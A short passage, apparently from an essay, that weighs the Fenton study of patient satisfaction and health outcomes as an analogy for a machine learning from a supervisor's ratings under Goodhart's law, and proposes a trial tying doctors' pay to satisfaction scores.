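The study also differs from the case of a machine that learns from its supervisor. The patients were rating their own care, whereas a doctor who rates the triage adviser has medical training and is judging decisions about other people. More importantly, Fenton and colleagues compared patients whose satisfaction happened to differ, and didn't measure what happens when someone tries to raise it, which is the situation Goodhart's law describes. A much closer test would be a trial that tied some doctors' pay to satisfaction scores, left other doctors' pay alone and compared their patients'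 health.
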